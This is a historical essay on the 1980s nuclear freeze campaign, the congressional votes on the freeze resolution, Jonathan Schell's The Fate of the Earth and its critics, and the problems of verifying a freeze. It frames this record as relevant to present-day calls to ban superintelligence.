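# Jonathan Schell, the nuclear freeze and Congress, and what their record predicts for a superintelligence ban

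## What the freeze campaign had to turn into law

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, at the same time and in a way that each could verify. American peace groups began promoting it in 1980, and by 1982 it was a mass movement. That year the journalist Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, a bestseller on human extinction. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate set the proposal aside that October. The comprehensive freeze never became binding law, meaning a statute, a ratified treaty or a funding limit that a government must obey. Since 2025 another campaign has asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all intellectual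 work. Its supporters also begin with a warning and need binding law, so the record of the freeze bears on their prospects.

### The arsenals and the stalled treaties

Around 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, according to the figure the freeze campaign used. The "strategic" ones could reach the other side's homeland from land-based missiles, submarines or bombers. Negotiators spent the 1970s trying to cap these weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman 1982), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, summarizes their progress. An interim agreement of 1972 limited the United States to 1,710 missile launchers on land and at sea and the Soviet Union to 2,348. The Americans accepted the smaller number because many of their missiles carried several warheads,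 each of which could strike a separate target. The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, would have brought both countries down to 2,250 launchers, a significant cut for the Soviet Union and a minimal one for the United States.

The Senate never voted on SALT II. Senators had already tied the treaty to a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. After Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to suspend consideration. Ronald Reagan, who took office a year later, disliked the treaty and did not ask the Senate to take it up again. Both governments still observed its terms more or less informally, and in May 1982 Reagan said he would not undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Either leader could have withdrawn such a promise at any time.

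People disagreed sharply about which side was ahead. *The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, sets out the comparison that freeze supporters made. The Soviet Union had more strategic missiles, and larger ones on land, while the United States had more warheads, many more long-range bombers and a lead in small, accurate cruise missiles. Supporters called this rough parity and therefore wanted to stop at once. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would lock in. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a critic counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 against at least nineteen Soviet ones. That total counts successive versions of the same missile separately; critics summarised by the National Academies named three new Soviet land-based missiles over the decade.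 Lowenthal and Freedman thought the question had no definitive answer, because the two forces differed too much in make-up to compare directly, and that a freeze would make each side's existing advantages and weaknesses more permanent.

On 2 October 1981 Reagan responded to the supposed gap by announcing a programme for bombers, submarines, command systems, strategic defence and the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. Lowenthal and Freedman put the projected cost at $180.2 billion over fiscal years 1982 to 1987, in 1982 dollars. A freeze would have suspended growth and modernisation in at least three of the five parts. In fiscal year 1983, it would have affected at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion the administration wanted for strategic forces. Congress had to approve that money every year, which gave it a power over the programme that it did not have over the negotiations.

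The freeze also raised a separate dispute over missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO had decided to station new American missiles there, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, in response to Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. The decision set off very large protests in European cities. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed all its intermediate-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. Santese (2023), drawing on the archives of the peace movement and the Reagan White House, argues in *The SDI* that the administration knew Moscow could not accept the offer and made it to look like the peacemaker. The objection to the freeze was that it would have stopped the American missiles before they arrived and left in place some 600 Soviet ones that could strike American allies. Supporters replied that Europe's safety depended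 on the overall balance between the superpowers, which a freeze would not disturb, but the objection was serious for any senator who cared about the alliance.

In the spring of 1982, the 1972 agreement had expired, SALT II was still on the Senate calendar, and no talks on strategic weapons were under way. Reagan did not propose the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) until 9 May 1982, almost sixteen months into his term. Lowenthal and Freedman described the delay as a void that freeze supporters in Congress and the country tried to fill.

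### Forsberg's Call

They filled it with a text that was by then two years old. Its author, Randall Forsberg, had come to the subject in 1968 through a temporary typing job at a peace research institute in Stockholm. She later studied military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded the small Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), she traced the movement to the failure of SALT II rather than to Reagan. She thought the treaty was weak because it cancelled no new weapons, and she was astonished that it still ran into so much trouble from the right.

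In December 1979 Forsberg spoke to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear organisation. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports that the groups behind the meeting were already promoting a halt by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. She was not the only source of the idea. Randy Kehler, who organised the first local vote on the freeze and later became the campaign's national coordinator, said in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that he took it from an amendment to SALT II that Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had introduced in 1979. Hatfield had proposed the halt as part of a treaty, the strongest form it could have taken, but the Senate put SALT II aside and his amendment with it.

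Forsberg drafted the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" over the following months, and in April 1980 her institute published it with the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, Forsberg wrote that 50,000 weapons already existed, that the United States and the Soviet Union planned 20,000 more, and that a fraction of the stockpile could destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour. She argued that new weapons accurate enough to hit the other side's missiles in their silos would make each government readier to fire first in a crisis, and that a freeze would keep the existing parity and open the way to reductions. The document closed by asking readers to take the message to their town councils, school boards and clubs.

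Over the next two years Forsberg specified what the halt would cover, notably in a *Scientific American* article of November 1982. As the National Academies summarise it, both countries would stop making plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons, testing and assembling warheads, and testing, producing or deploying missiles designed to carry them. The halt would also cover new or additional aircraft built mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. Each side could repair what it had, replace worn-out missiles with the same type, and replace submarines one for one with new ones that carried only existing missiles. Aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs were a harder case, and she offered several ways of handling them.

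The freeze proposal was more than a slogan, but the National Academies found no authoritative, detailed statement of its provisions, and the versions on local ballots and in Congress differed in scope. Verification was the weakest point. Forsberg maintained that each country's own means of observation, such as satellites, would be enough. Lowenthal and Freedman agreed for weapons deployment and full missile tests, which are hard to hide, but wrote that checking production might require inspectors on the ground, whom the Soviet Union had often resisted. Negotiators would have had to settle all these questions before a treaty text existed, and critics who shared the aim expected that to take years.

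### The plan for 1980 to 1984

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, also wrote a plan for winning the freeze, covering 1980 to 1984. According to Wittner, peace organisations would endorse the proposal first, followed by major interest groups. A public education campaign would then aim to convert what Wittner calls Middle America, and only after that would the movement take the issue into electoral politics. They chose this order because peace groups could supply thousands of committed workers but could not win alone. Santese quotes Forsberg's view that no major disarmament effort could succeed without "the majority of middle class, middle-of-the-road citizens".

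Supporters in western Massachusetts soon got ahead of the timetable. To the dismay of the movement's leaders, they put the question on the ballot in November 1980, and it carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted. In March 1981 the first national conference, at Georgetown University in Washington, adopted its own strategy and set four phases. Macmillan lists these as demonstrating the idea's potential, building public support, pressing policymakers while provoking a national debate, and making the freeze a national policy objective.

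The first plan, as Wittner describes it, ends with elections, and the second, as Macmillan describes it, ends with a policy objective. Neither account includes a legal instrument. The activists at Georgetown expected the government's response to be "primarily dependent on the extent of public support for the freeze", according to their strategy paper, which Santese quotes. That was a reasonable guess about a government open to persuasion, but it didn't address what Congress should pass if the president refused to negotiate.

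### What binds and what does not

US law offered roughly three ways to make a nuclear policy compulsory. The first was a treaty, which would have been the most natural form for a verified halt by two countries. The president negotiates a treaty, and two thirds of the senators present must consent before he can ratify it, so 34 senators can block one even when all 100 vote. Congress cannot open negotiations by itself, and President Reagan opposed the freeze.

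A bill needs a majority in each chamber and the president's signature to become law, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Congress could forbid the US government to test warheads or build missiles, but it had no authority over the Soviet government. The campaign wanted both countries to stop, so a statute that met its demand would have had to make the American halt conditional on a Soviet one.

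The third way, a funding limit, is a clause in a spending or defence law that forbids spending on a particular weapon or test, or sets conditions on it. It is also a statute, so the president can veto it, but only by vetoing the whole bill. The campaign turned to this method only in December 1983, after the main votes on the freeze resolution, when its fourth national conference decided to press Congress to suspend money for warhead tests and for new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, provided that the Soviet Union stopped the same activities.

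Members of Congress can also vote to state an opinion, often through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president and normally lacks the force of law. A joint resolution does go to the president and, like a bill, becomes law if he signs it. Congress had used one in 1972 to approve the interim SALT agreement. In March 1982, Hatfield and Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts chose the joint form for the freeze, and their House allies did the same.

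The freeze resolution was a list of aims. It said the two countries "should" pursue a complete halt to the arms race, "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual and verifiable freeze, and go on to reductions. The version that passed the House in 1983 also consisted of objectives that the START talks "should" have. Neither version stopped a test, cancelled a missile or withheld any money. If both chambers had passed either one and Reagan had signed it, it would formally have been a law, but the Pentagon could have gone on building the same weapons.

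The drafting of other measures in 1982 suggests that members put little weight on legal form. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner wrote a rival proposal, with Reagan's support, for a freeze only after cuts to equal levels. It was a joint resolution in the Senate and a concurrent one in the House. Sources differ on the wording of a freeze resolution that reached the House floor that August. The Heritage Foundation prints a clause under which the United States "should" promptly approve SALT II, while Lowenthal and Freedman quote the same clause with "shall". Even with "shall", the treaty would still have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

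Some senators took the joint form seriously. In September 1982 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee reported on a joint resolution that praised Reagan's START proposal and asked the United States not to undercut the SALT agreements. The subcommittee found the measure "an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power" and advised the Senate to reject it. This finding did not bind the courts, but it showed that even a mild statement about arms control could meet a constitutional objection if members wrote it as law.

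The Senate had made a similar appeal in 1970, when it passed a resolution calling on the president to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately suspend further development of strategic weapons. The agreement the two countries reached in 1972 capped launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile.

### Timeline, 1979 to 1992

Most of the dates to 1984 come from Lowenthal and Freedman, the National Academies and Santese.

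| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1979 | Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II |
| December 1979 | NATO decides to station new US missiles in Europe |
| December 1979 | Forsberg proposes a two-sided freeze to Mobilization for Survival |
| January 1980 | Carter asks the Senate to suspend consideration of SALT II |
| April 1980 | Four organisations publish the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" |
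| November 1980 | Reagan wins the presidency; western Massachusetts votes for a freeze |
| March 1981 | The freeze campaign holds its first national conference |
| 2 October 1981 | Reagan announces his strategic weapons programme |
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan offers the zero option on missiles in Europe |
| 10 March 1982 | Members introduce the Kennedy–Hatfield freeze resolution in both chambers |
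| 9 May 1982 | Reagan proposes START |
| 12 June 1982 | Demonstrators fill Central Park in the largest US political rally up to that time |
| 5 August 1982 | The House replaces a freeze resolution with a rival text, 204 to 202 |
| 2 November 1982 | Freeze measures win in eight of nine states, after Wisconsin's approval in September |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research plan for a shield against missiles |
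| 4 May 1983 | The House passes an amended freeze resolution, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | The Senate votes 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's freeze amendment |
| December 1983 | The campaign turns to funding limits |
| November 1984 | Reagan wins re-election against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 1987 | The freeze campaign merges with the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy |
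| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign a treaty that eliminates intermediate-range missiles |
| July 1991 | President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev sign the START treaty |
| October 1992 | Bush signs a spending law that suspends US nuclear tests for nine months |

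## Writing the warning: the argument of The Fate of the Earth

Forsberg wrote the Call to win support for a proposal, and she described the danger only as far as the proposal required. By contrast, Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) has some 230 pages on the danger and about two on immediate measures. Schell was a staff writer at The New Yorker who had already published two books on the American war in Vietnam. The magazine ran his three essays on nuclear weapons in February 1982, and Alfred A. Knopf published them as a book on 26 April. Knopf had ordered a third printing before the end of the month.

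### From the bomb to the nation-state

American and Soviet leaders had said for decades that a nuclear war might end the world. Schell complained that they rarely distinguished between the ruin of the countries at war, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction and the death of all life on earth. He thought these outcomes called for different political responses, so he tried to judge how likely each was. Most of his sources were official, including the government's standard textbook on the effects of nuclear weapons, a 1975 study by the National Academy of Sciences and a 1979 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. He also interviewed scientists.

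In the first essay, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", Schell describes what a one-megaton bomb and then a twenty-megaton bomb would do to New York. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about eighty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. He then considers a 10,000-megaton attack on the whole United States, and finally the effects on countries that no bomb had hit.

The most serious of these worldwide effects was the loss of ozone. A large nuclear explosion makes the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, and the fireball carries the resulting gases up to the stratosphere, where they destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would harm crops, insects and the single-celled organisms that feed the rest of the ocean. Schell cites experiments on an alga that dives when the sun comes out. With 16 per cent less ozone, the light would kill it before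 it got deep enough. Other effects in his account were milder. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that fallout from a 10,000-megaton war would raise the world's cancer death rate by about 2 per cent. Surface temperatures might fall by a degree or two Fahrenheit, which could still end wheat-growing in Canada.

The second essay, "The Second Death", opens with an imaginary council that has the power to do anything to save humanity from nuclear weapons. The council destroys the weapons, then the factories that made them, then the factories that made those factories, and finally the blueprints. After each step, the world can still rebuild what was destroyed because people know the physics. Schell concluded that no measure could remove the danger completely, and that a political arrangement to contain it would have to last as long as the knowledge did.

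Schell then separated extinction from mass death by comparing two catastrophes. In one, a war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and may one day repopulate the earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early but the species still ends. The second case isolates the loss of all the people who would otherwise have been born. A war of extinction would cause both losses, and he feared that people overwhelmed by the billions of deaths would overlook the loss of future generations.

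The last essay, "The Choice", blames the danger on national sovereignty, which Schell defined by a state's right and power to go to war for its interests. Before nuclear weapons, war could settle disputes between states because one side ran out of strength before both were destroyed. Two nuclear powers could destroy each other before either ran out of strength, so neither could win a war. Governments kept the weapons anyway to protect their independence. Schell compared these governments to people in a room with one bomb that would kill everyone, each holding a switch and threatening to press it if anyone took his valuables.

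### The steps of the argument

Schell set out his reasons for acting at the end of the first essay. They come to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A full-scale nuclear war could cause human extinction, though nobody can show that it would.
2. Extinction is unlike any other loss, because it would end every human purpose and leave nobody to try again.
3. Even a small chance of an unlimited loss is unlimitedly bad.
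4. People therefore have no right to take the chance, and must treat nuclear weapons as if their use were certain to end the species.

The conclusion is about moral conduct and is not a prediction. Schell gave four reasons extinction might not happen: there might be no war, the two sides might not fire everything, the effects on the atmosphere might be moderate, and nature might recover from severe ones. He even allowed that extinction might be unlikely if war came. Many of his critics attacked the first premise as though he had claimed more than this.

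### Could a nuclear war end the species?

The most detailed scientific criticism came from Brian Martin, an active member of the peace movement who worked in the mathematics department of the Australian National University. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin (1983) argued that Schell had repeatedly chosen the worst interpretation of his sources, though he agreed that a nuclear war would be one of the greatest disasters in history. Three magazines rejected the paper, although the Journal of Peace Research had published a related article of his in 1982.

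Martin's main objection concerned the size of the warheads. Only an explosion of about a megaton or more sends a fireball high enough to put much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. Schell used studies from the mid-1970s, which predicted that 10,000 megatons could destroy half or more of the northern hemisphere's ozone for a few years. Since then both superpowers had been replacing large warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones, which destroy more on the ground and barely affect the ozone. Martin called the remaining threat from ultraviolet light negligible. He added that sunlight at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as it does at middle latitudes, and that people and animals there are not known to go blind more often. That is a good reply to Schell's warning about blindness, but it is less convincing for crops and plankton, which Schell argued would have little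 time to adapt to a sudden change.

Martin also disputed Schell's estimate of direct deaths. Schell had calculated that 10,000 megatons, spread evenly over the United States and exploded at ground level, would expose the whole country to ten times a fatal dose of radiation. In practice some bombs would explode in the air, the fallout would be patchy, and an ordinary basement could cut the dose by a factor of ten or more. Martin expected at least several tens of millions of Americans to survive. He put the entire Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and doubted that even half of it could reach the United States. An attacker would need another 10,000 megatons for Europe and the same amount for China. In his worst case, about 500 million people would die directly and perhaps several hundred million more would die from the collapse of farming and trade, leaving some four billion alive.

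Samuel Cohen, a career nuclear weapons physicist, had no sympathy with the peace movement but made a similar point about warheads. In Reason's *Irresponsible Warnings*, he objected to the twenty-megaton bombs in Schell's account. Schell had cited an estimate that the Soviet Union had at least 113 of them, but Cohen wrote that it had not tested a weapon of that size for almost twenty years. He also quoted a Soviet military journal to show that Soviet planners meant to destroy weapons and war production, not to exterminate the American population. This second point is weaker, because a published doctrine does not determine what happens in a war. Dennis Wrong, a sociologist and also a critic of Schell, noted in Partisan Review (1983) that even a "surgical" strike would kill ten or twenty million people, since it would have to include Moscow or Washington.

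Wrong also pointed out that several of the authorities Schell relied on had explicitly rejected the possibility that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Schell's argument that humanity might go extinct therefore depended heavily on what scientists did not know. He argued that they did not understand how the damage to the air, the oceans and living things would combine, and that their list of effects was probably incomplete.

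Later in 1982 two scientists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, calculated another effect: smoke from burning cities and forests could cut sunlight by a factor of between 2 and 150 for several months. Martin accepted that Schell had been right to expect surprises. He thought the darkness could destroy a season's crops and cause widespread starvation in some regions, but that this was still far from extinction. Schell made more of the effect in his next book, *The Abolition* (1984). According to The New York Review of Books, he wrote of a world plunged into cold and darkness for months and quoted the biologist Paul Ehrlich on damage to almost all land plants in the northern hemisphere. Later readers sometimes credit the first book with this idea. A 2020 New Republic essay on both books describes the "nuclear winter" in *The Fate of the Earth*, but the 1982 text contains only the degree or two of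 cooling.

Given what scientists knew in 1983, hundreds of millions of deaths was a well-supported estimate and extinction was, in Martin's words, a "remote possibility." Schell could accept that assessment and still make his argument if the other two premises held.

### What would extinction cost?

Schell knew that the loss of future people was hard to think about. The unborn have no names or faces, and he asked who would be the victim of the crime of preventing their existence. His answer drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described a "common world" of institutions, works and knowledge that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. He argued that extinction would destroy that world for the living too, because their actions get part of their meaning from the people who come after them.

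Wrong found the emphasis on the unborn so insistent that it reminded him of the campaign against abortion. He suggested, half joking, that a few selected people might go to Tristan da Cunha or some remote cavern with a historical archive and no physics textbooks. Such a refuge would be an adequate answer to the nuclear danger if only the survival of the species counted, which suggests that the billions of deaths matter in their own right. Schell agreed, and treated those deaths and the extinction of the species as separate losses. His argument against escaping into space also applies to a refuge. Wherever people went, they would take the knowledge of how to build the weapons with them.

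Wrong also asked whether Schell had made survival so absolute a value that surrender to the Soviet Union would become acceptable. Schell denied that he meant this. He argued that liberty, socialism and every other cause need living people to hold them, so nobody could defend any of them by risking extinction. That answers someone who would rather see the species die than live under Soviet rule, but it does not help a government decide how much freedom to risk to make an unlikely catastrophe slightly less likely. In *The Abolition* he gave the opposing view more credit, writing that the most honest case for having nuclear weapons was that liberty was worth the risk.

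Martin did not dispute that extinction would be uniquely bad, and he thought extraordinary efforts to prevent it were "not unreasonable". But he considered the idea misplaced in a book about nuclear war. He thought biological warfare, genetic engineering and some kinds of ecological damage were more likely to end the species, though he admitted he had studied them less closely.

### Is a small chance enough?

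Schell defended his third premise with what he called a mathematical analogy: "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Suppose that a policy has a probability *p* of leading to extinction and that extinction is a loss of size *L*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*. If *L* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for any *p* above zero, however small. Schell could therefore say that the possibility of extinction was morally the same as its certainty.

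The analogy leads to a conclusion that Schell plainly did not believe. He had also argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, so some risk of extinction remains even after complete disarmament. If any such risk counts as an infinite loss, then disarmament, a freeze and a continued arms race are all equally bad. But Schell thought the size of the risk mattered. He imagined a clock showing how much time the world could be sure of having before a nuclear war, and he wanted to move its hands from seconds to years and then to centuries.

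A modified version avoids the problem by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss. A small probability of extinction still justifies a great effort, and every reduction in that probability is worth something. But then the size of the probability matters again, as do the objections of Martin and Cohen, and anyone proposing a remedy must show that it would lower the risk.

Wrong doubted Schell's remedy. He thought nuclear weapons had prevented a third world war fought with conventional weapons, which would have been more destructive than the first two. Schell, too, believed that the long peace between the superpowers was almost certainly due to nuclear weapons. If so, giving them up is also a gamble, and a government cannot use the rule against gambling to choose between keeping them and giving them up.

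Schell replied that deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, would eventually fail through human or mechanical error. He also thought it illogical. A country already destroyed by a first strike would have no reason to strike back, since it would have nothing left to defend and might finish off the species. An enemy who understood this would have no reason to believe the threat. Wrong pointed out that this assumes a first strike that annihilates the whole country, which only a mad leadership would order. A sane one would aim at missile silos and bombers, leaving the victim with much to protect. This objection weakens Schell's argument about logic more than his argument about mistakes. The real disagreement was about how often deterrence would fail over a century or more, and fewer than forty years of experience could not settle it.

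### What Schell asked for

Schell named two "ultimate requirements". The first was complete disarmament, conventional as well as nuclear, because a country losing a conventional war would be tempted to build the bomb again. The second was a political means of settling the disputes that states had settled by war. He admitted that this was inconsistent with national sovereignty and said states would have to give it up. He did not say what would replace it, and wrote that he had "left to others those awesome, urgent tasks".

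For the present, Schell asked each person to make known their wish for the species to survive, perhaps through a phone call to a friend or a community meeting. He then compared the world to a bus speeding towards a cliff, whose passengers should make the driver brake before they discuss anything else. The brake was "at a minimum, a freeze on the further deployment of nuclear weapons" by every country, including those that did not yet have them. His freeze covered more countries than the campaign's, but it left out testing and production. He thought it would be better still to halve the superpowers' arsenals, as the diplomat George Kennan had proposed.

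Schell supported short-term measures as long as nobody mistook them for a solution. He wrote that a nurse may give a dying patient an aspirin if she does not claim that it makes surgery unnecessary. By this standard the freeze was an aspirin, because it would have left the existing warheads in place and both governments free to use them. An American senator who accepted everything in the book could vote for a freeze resolution as a first step, but had no bill to introduce that would bring about the rest of what it called for.

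Reviewers objected more to Schell's solution than to his warning. Time's *Press* page, which reported scepticism after an initial rush of praise, called a world government "of unspecified political complexion" an immodest proposal. Wrong asked how a world authority would stop groups from rearming in secret, since their ethnic and ideological quarrels would outlast the nation-state. He suspected it would need a police force with totalitarian reach. He preferred to argue about how much deterrence was enough.

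Martin, unlike most reviewers, agreed with Schell about the nation-state, but he found no account in the book of how to change it. Schell wrote that "we" had planned our own extinction, whereas Martin blamed particular elites, who benefited from military power and would not give it up just because a book had frightened them. He also thought fear was a poor basis for a long campaign, since it can paralyse people. Those who believe the end may come at any moment will see no time for slow local work and will appeal to national leaders instead. The freeze campaign fits this criticism only in part. It did end up appealing to Congress, but its founders had meant to educate the public first, and the freeze gave frightened people something definite to ask for.

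### The Abolition

Schell took up the missing plan himself in *The Abolition*. He now looked for a way to get rid of nuclear weapons without first founding a world government, in which, he wrote, the world showed "virtually no interest". As The New Republic outlines the plan, governments would first take their missiles off high alert and remove the warheads, so that a nuclear war would need weeks or months of preparation. They would then abolish the weapons but keep the knowledge of how to rebuild them. A country thinking of cheating would know that others could rearm too, and this would deter it much as the weapons had. International inspectors would look for violations, and countries could build missile defences as extra protection.

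The idea was already in the first book, where Schell had written that in a disarmed world "knowledge is the deterrent". But in 1982 he had insisted that nuclear disarmament could not happen while countries kept their conventional armies and their sovereignty. By 1984 he was willing to leave both in place for the time being.

| | Freeze campaign | *The Fate of the Earth* | *The Abolition* |
|---|---|---|---|
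| Nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union keep what they have and add nothing new | All countries give them up | Countries give them up but can rebuild them |
| Ordinary weapons | No change | All countries give them up | Countries keep them |
| National sovereignty | No change | States relinquish it | States keep it for now |
| What holds the agreement together | Satellites and other means of verification | A new political system, which Schell left to others | Inspection and the fear that others would rearm |

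Schell's later plan was much closer to something governments could write into a treaty. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books, a former chief scientific adviser on defence in Britain, called it "a sad letdown" and summed it up as an instruction to "agree to agree". He asked whose status quo the agreement would preserve, and how. The objection is fair, because the superpowers had failed to bring even a modest limit such as SALT II into force, and Schell was now asking them to abolish their arsenals on the strength of a shared interest. The reviewer also quoted Schell's reply to those who thought he had overstated the risk of extinction. Schell had said that people must learn to judge and act "in the midst of uncertainty", but he still maintained that they should act as though extinction were certain.

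### The book and the movement

The freeze movement began before the book appeared, though accounts of the period sometimes say that the book created it. Fandom's online encyclopedia entry, *The Fate of the Earth*, says that it "instigated" the movement. The Call and the first local votes date from 1980, and the campaign held its first national conference eleven months before The New Yorker printed the first of Schell's essays. Schell wrote on the second page that public opinion in Europe and the United States had very recently begun "stirring awake". The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution reached Congress between the magazine articles and the book.

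Stanford University Press, which published the later edition *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition* (2000), makes a smaller claim, that Schell's two books helped to focus national attention on the freeze. That is plausible for *The Fate of the Earth*. A few weeks after the essays appeared, Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* listed it among the most talked-about books of the year, before it was in the shops. *The Abolition* came too late to do much, since the House and the Senate had both held their main freeze votes in 1983.

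The effect of even *The Fate of the Earth* is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. Time counted some 40 new books on nuclear issues due out in 1982, including a paperback primer with a first printing of 100,000 copies. Later that year it reported that about 250 books on nuclear weapons were available, more than ten times as many as a decade earlier. It gave most of the credit for the increase to the Reagan administration, whose officials kept suggesting that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. One of them told a reporter in 1981 that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. In Time's view, such remarks drew new readers to the books and new voters to the freeze, so both groups would have grown even if neither the books nor the freeze had influenced the other.

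The clearest evidence of the book's influence comes from people who were already active or ready to become so. Wrong, reviewing it in Partisan Review, called it "almost instantly a scriptural text" for the peace movement and reported that demonstrations and protest groups had taken its title as their name. He also knew several people who said it had convinced them that the nuclear powers should disarm at once, though he suspected that they had long been inclined to think so.

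## Choosing a demand and showing support for it

Some of Schell's readers wanted the nuclear powers to disarm at once. The freeze campaign asked for much less, because it needed support from people who had never belonged to a peace group. Forsberg told Time that her goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

### Why the demand covered both countries

In mid-1979, according to Wittner, Forsberg was still urging peace groups to unite behind two goals, a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second goal. Delegates to the campaign's 1981 conference argued over much the same choice. Some wanted the freeze for its own sake, while others, including Forsberg, hoped it would lead to a wider challenge to militarism. According to Macmillan's history, they kept to the freeze alone, as a goal "small enough to be achievable,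 and large enough to be inspiring."

Americans could have carried out a unilateral freeze, since Congress controlled the money for new weapons. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies of public attitudes, found that the typical person did not support one. About 77 per cent of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education.

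Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament made the opposite choice and called for the West to disarm first, hoping world opinion would push the Soviet Union to follow. Its membership grew from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985, so a unilateral demand could attract committed people. But the campaign did not win over Margaret Thatcher's government, which supported stationing the new American missiles in Europe.

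Abolition would have removed the danger instead of capping it. Forsberg's Call put abolition off until after a freeze and then reductions. Abolition faced political obstacles, and it is also much harder to police than a freeze. According to the National Academies, each superpower had some 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. A few dozen secret ones would therefore have made little difference under a freeze but could have been decisive in a disarmed world.

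A freeze by both countries also had drawbacks, because it needed Soviet consent and an American president willing to negotiate. The Soviet government's public position was encouraging. In May 1982 Leonid Brezhnev offered to freeze the number of strategic weapons as soon as talks began, and in October 1983 his successors proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it that December by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against. The Reagan administration dismissed the proposal as propaganda and never opened the negotiations that would have tested it. Meanwhile, the Soviet press praised American freeze supporters, which did not help a campaign trying to look mainstream.

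Some arms control specialists thought the freeze asked for too little. SALT II would have made the Soviet Union retire launchers, whereas a freeze left every existing weapon in place. If Moscow liked the frozen balance, it would have had no reason to negotiate cuts afterwards. Supporters expected serious talks on reductions once both sides had stopped building. The campaign also gained influential allies who doubted that anyone could negotiate a freeze quickly but endorsed it to push Reagan into talks.

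### How well each country could check on the other

The SALT agreements limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. A freeze would also have covered testing and production, which would have required monitoring laboratories, test ranges and factories.

Lowenthal and Freedman presumed that deployment would be the easiest part of a freeze to monitor, because installing weapons involves so much visible activity. Missiles on mobile launchers are harder to count than missiles in silos, but Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas of the Federation of American Scientists' staff pointed out in *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) that the Reagan administration was already publishing exact numbers of mobile SS-20 launchers. It had even accused Moscow of breaking its own moratorium on them. As the Heritage Foundation objected, however, satellites could not show whether a missile in its silo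 carried one warhead or a dozen, or whether engineers had improved its guidance.

Tests of complete missiles were also fairly easy to follow. American listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China covered the Soviet test ranges, and a large radar in Alaska tracked the warheads as they fell. Paine and Karas estimated that a new missile or a major redesign needed 20 to 30 test flights, which the United States could monitor with high confidence. Tests of separate components were much harder to detect, but they gave the military less reason to trust the finished weapon.

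Under Carter, negotiators from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had made progress toward a complete ban on nuclear test explosions. They had agreed to put unmanned seismic stations in all three countries and to allow inspections of suspicious events, although about half the details were still open. The Reagan administration refused to resume the talks, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify such a ban.

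Production was the most serious problem. Lowenthal and Freedman called it difficult to monitor, especially if the weapons never moved to a launch site or were built close to one. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 missiles added to the worry because they left their silos intact when fired, so crews could in principle load a second missile.

Paine and Karas replied that American intelligence knew a great deal about Soviet factories. In 1981 defence intelligence officials told Congress that they had identified 134 final assembly plants for Soviet weapons of all kinds and more than 3,500 supporting installations. They counted 49 plants that made missile equipment. Satellites could show whether a known missile plant had closed. The plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium were also large and well known, and international inspectors already had methods for checking civilian reactors.

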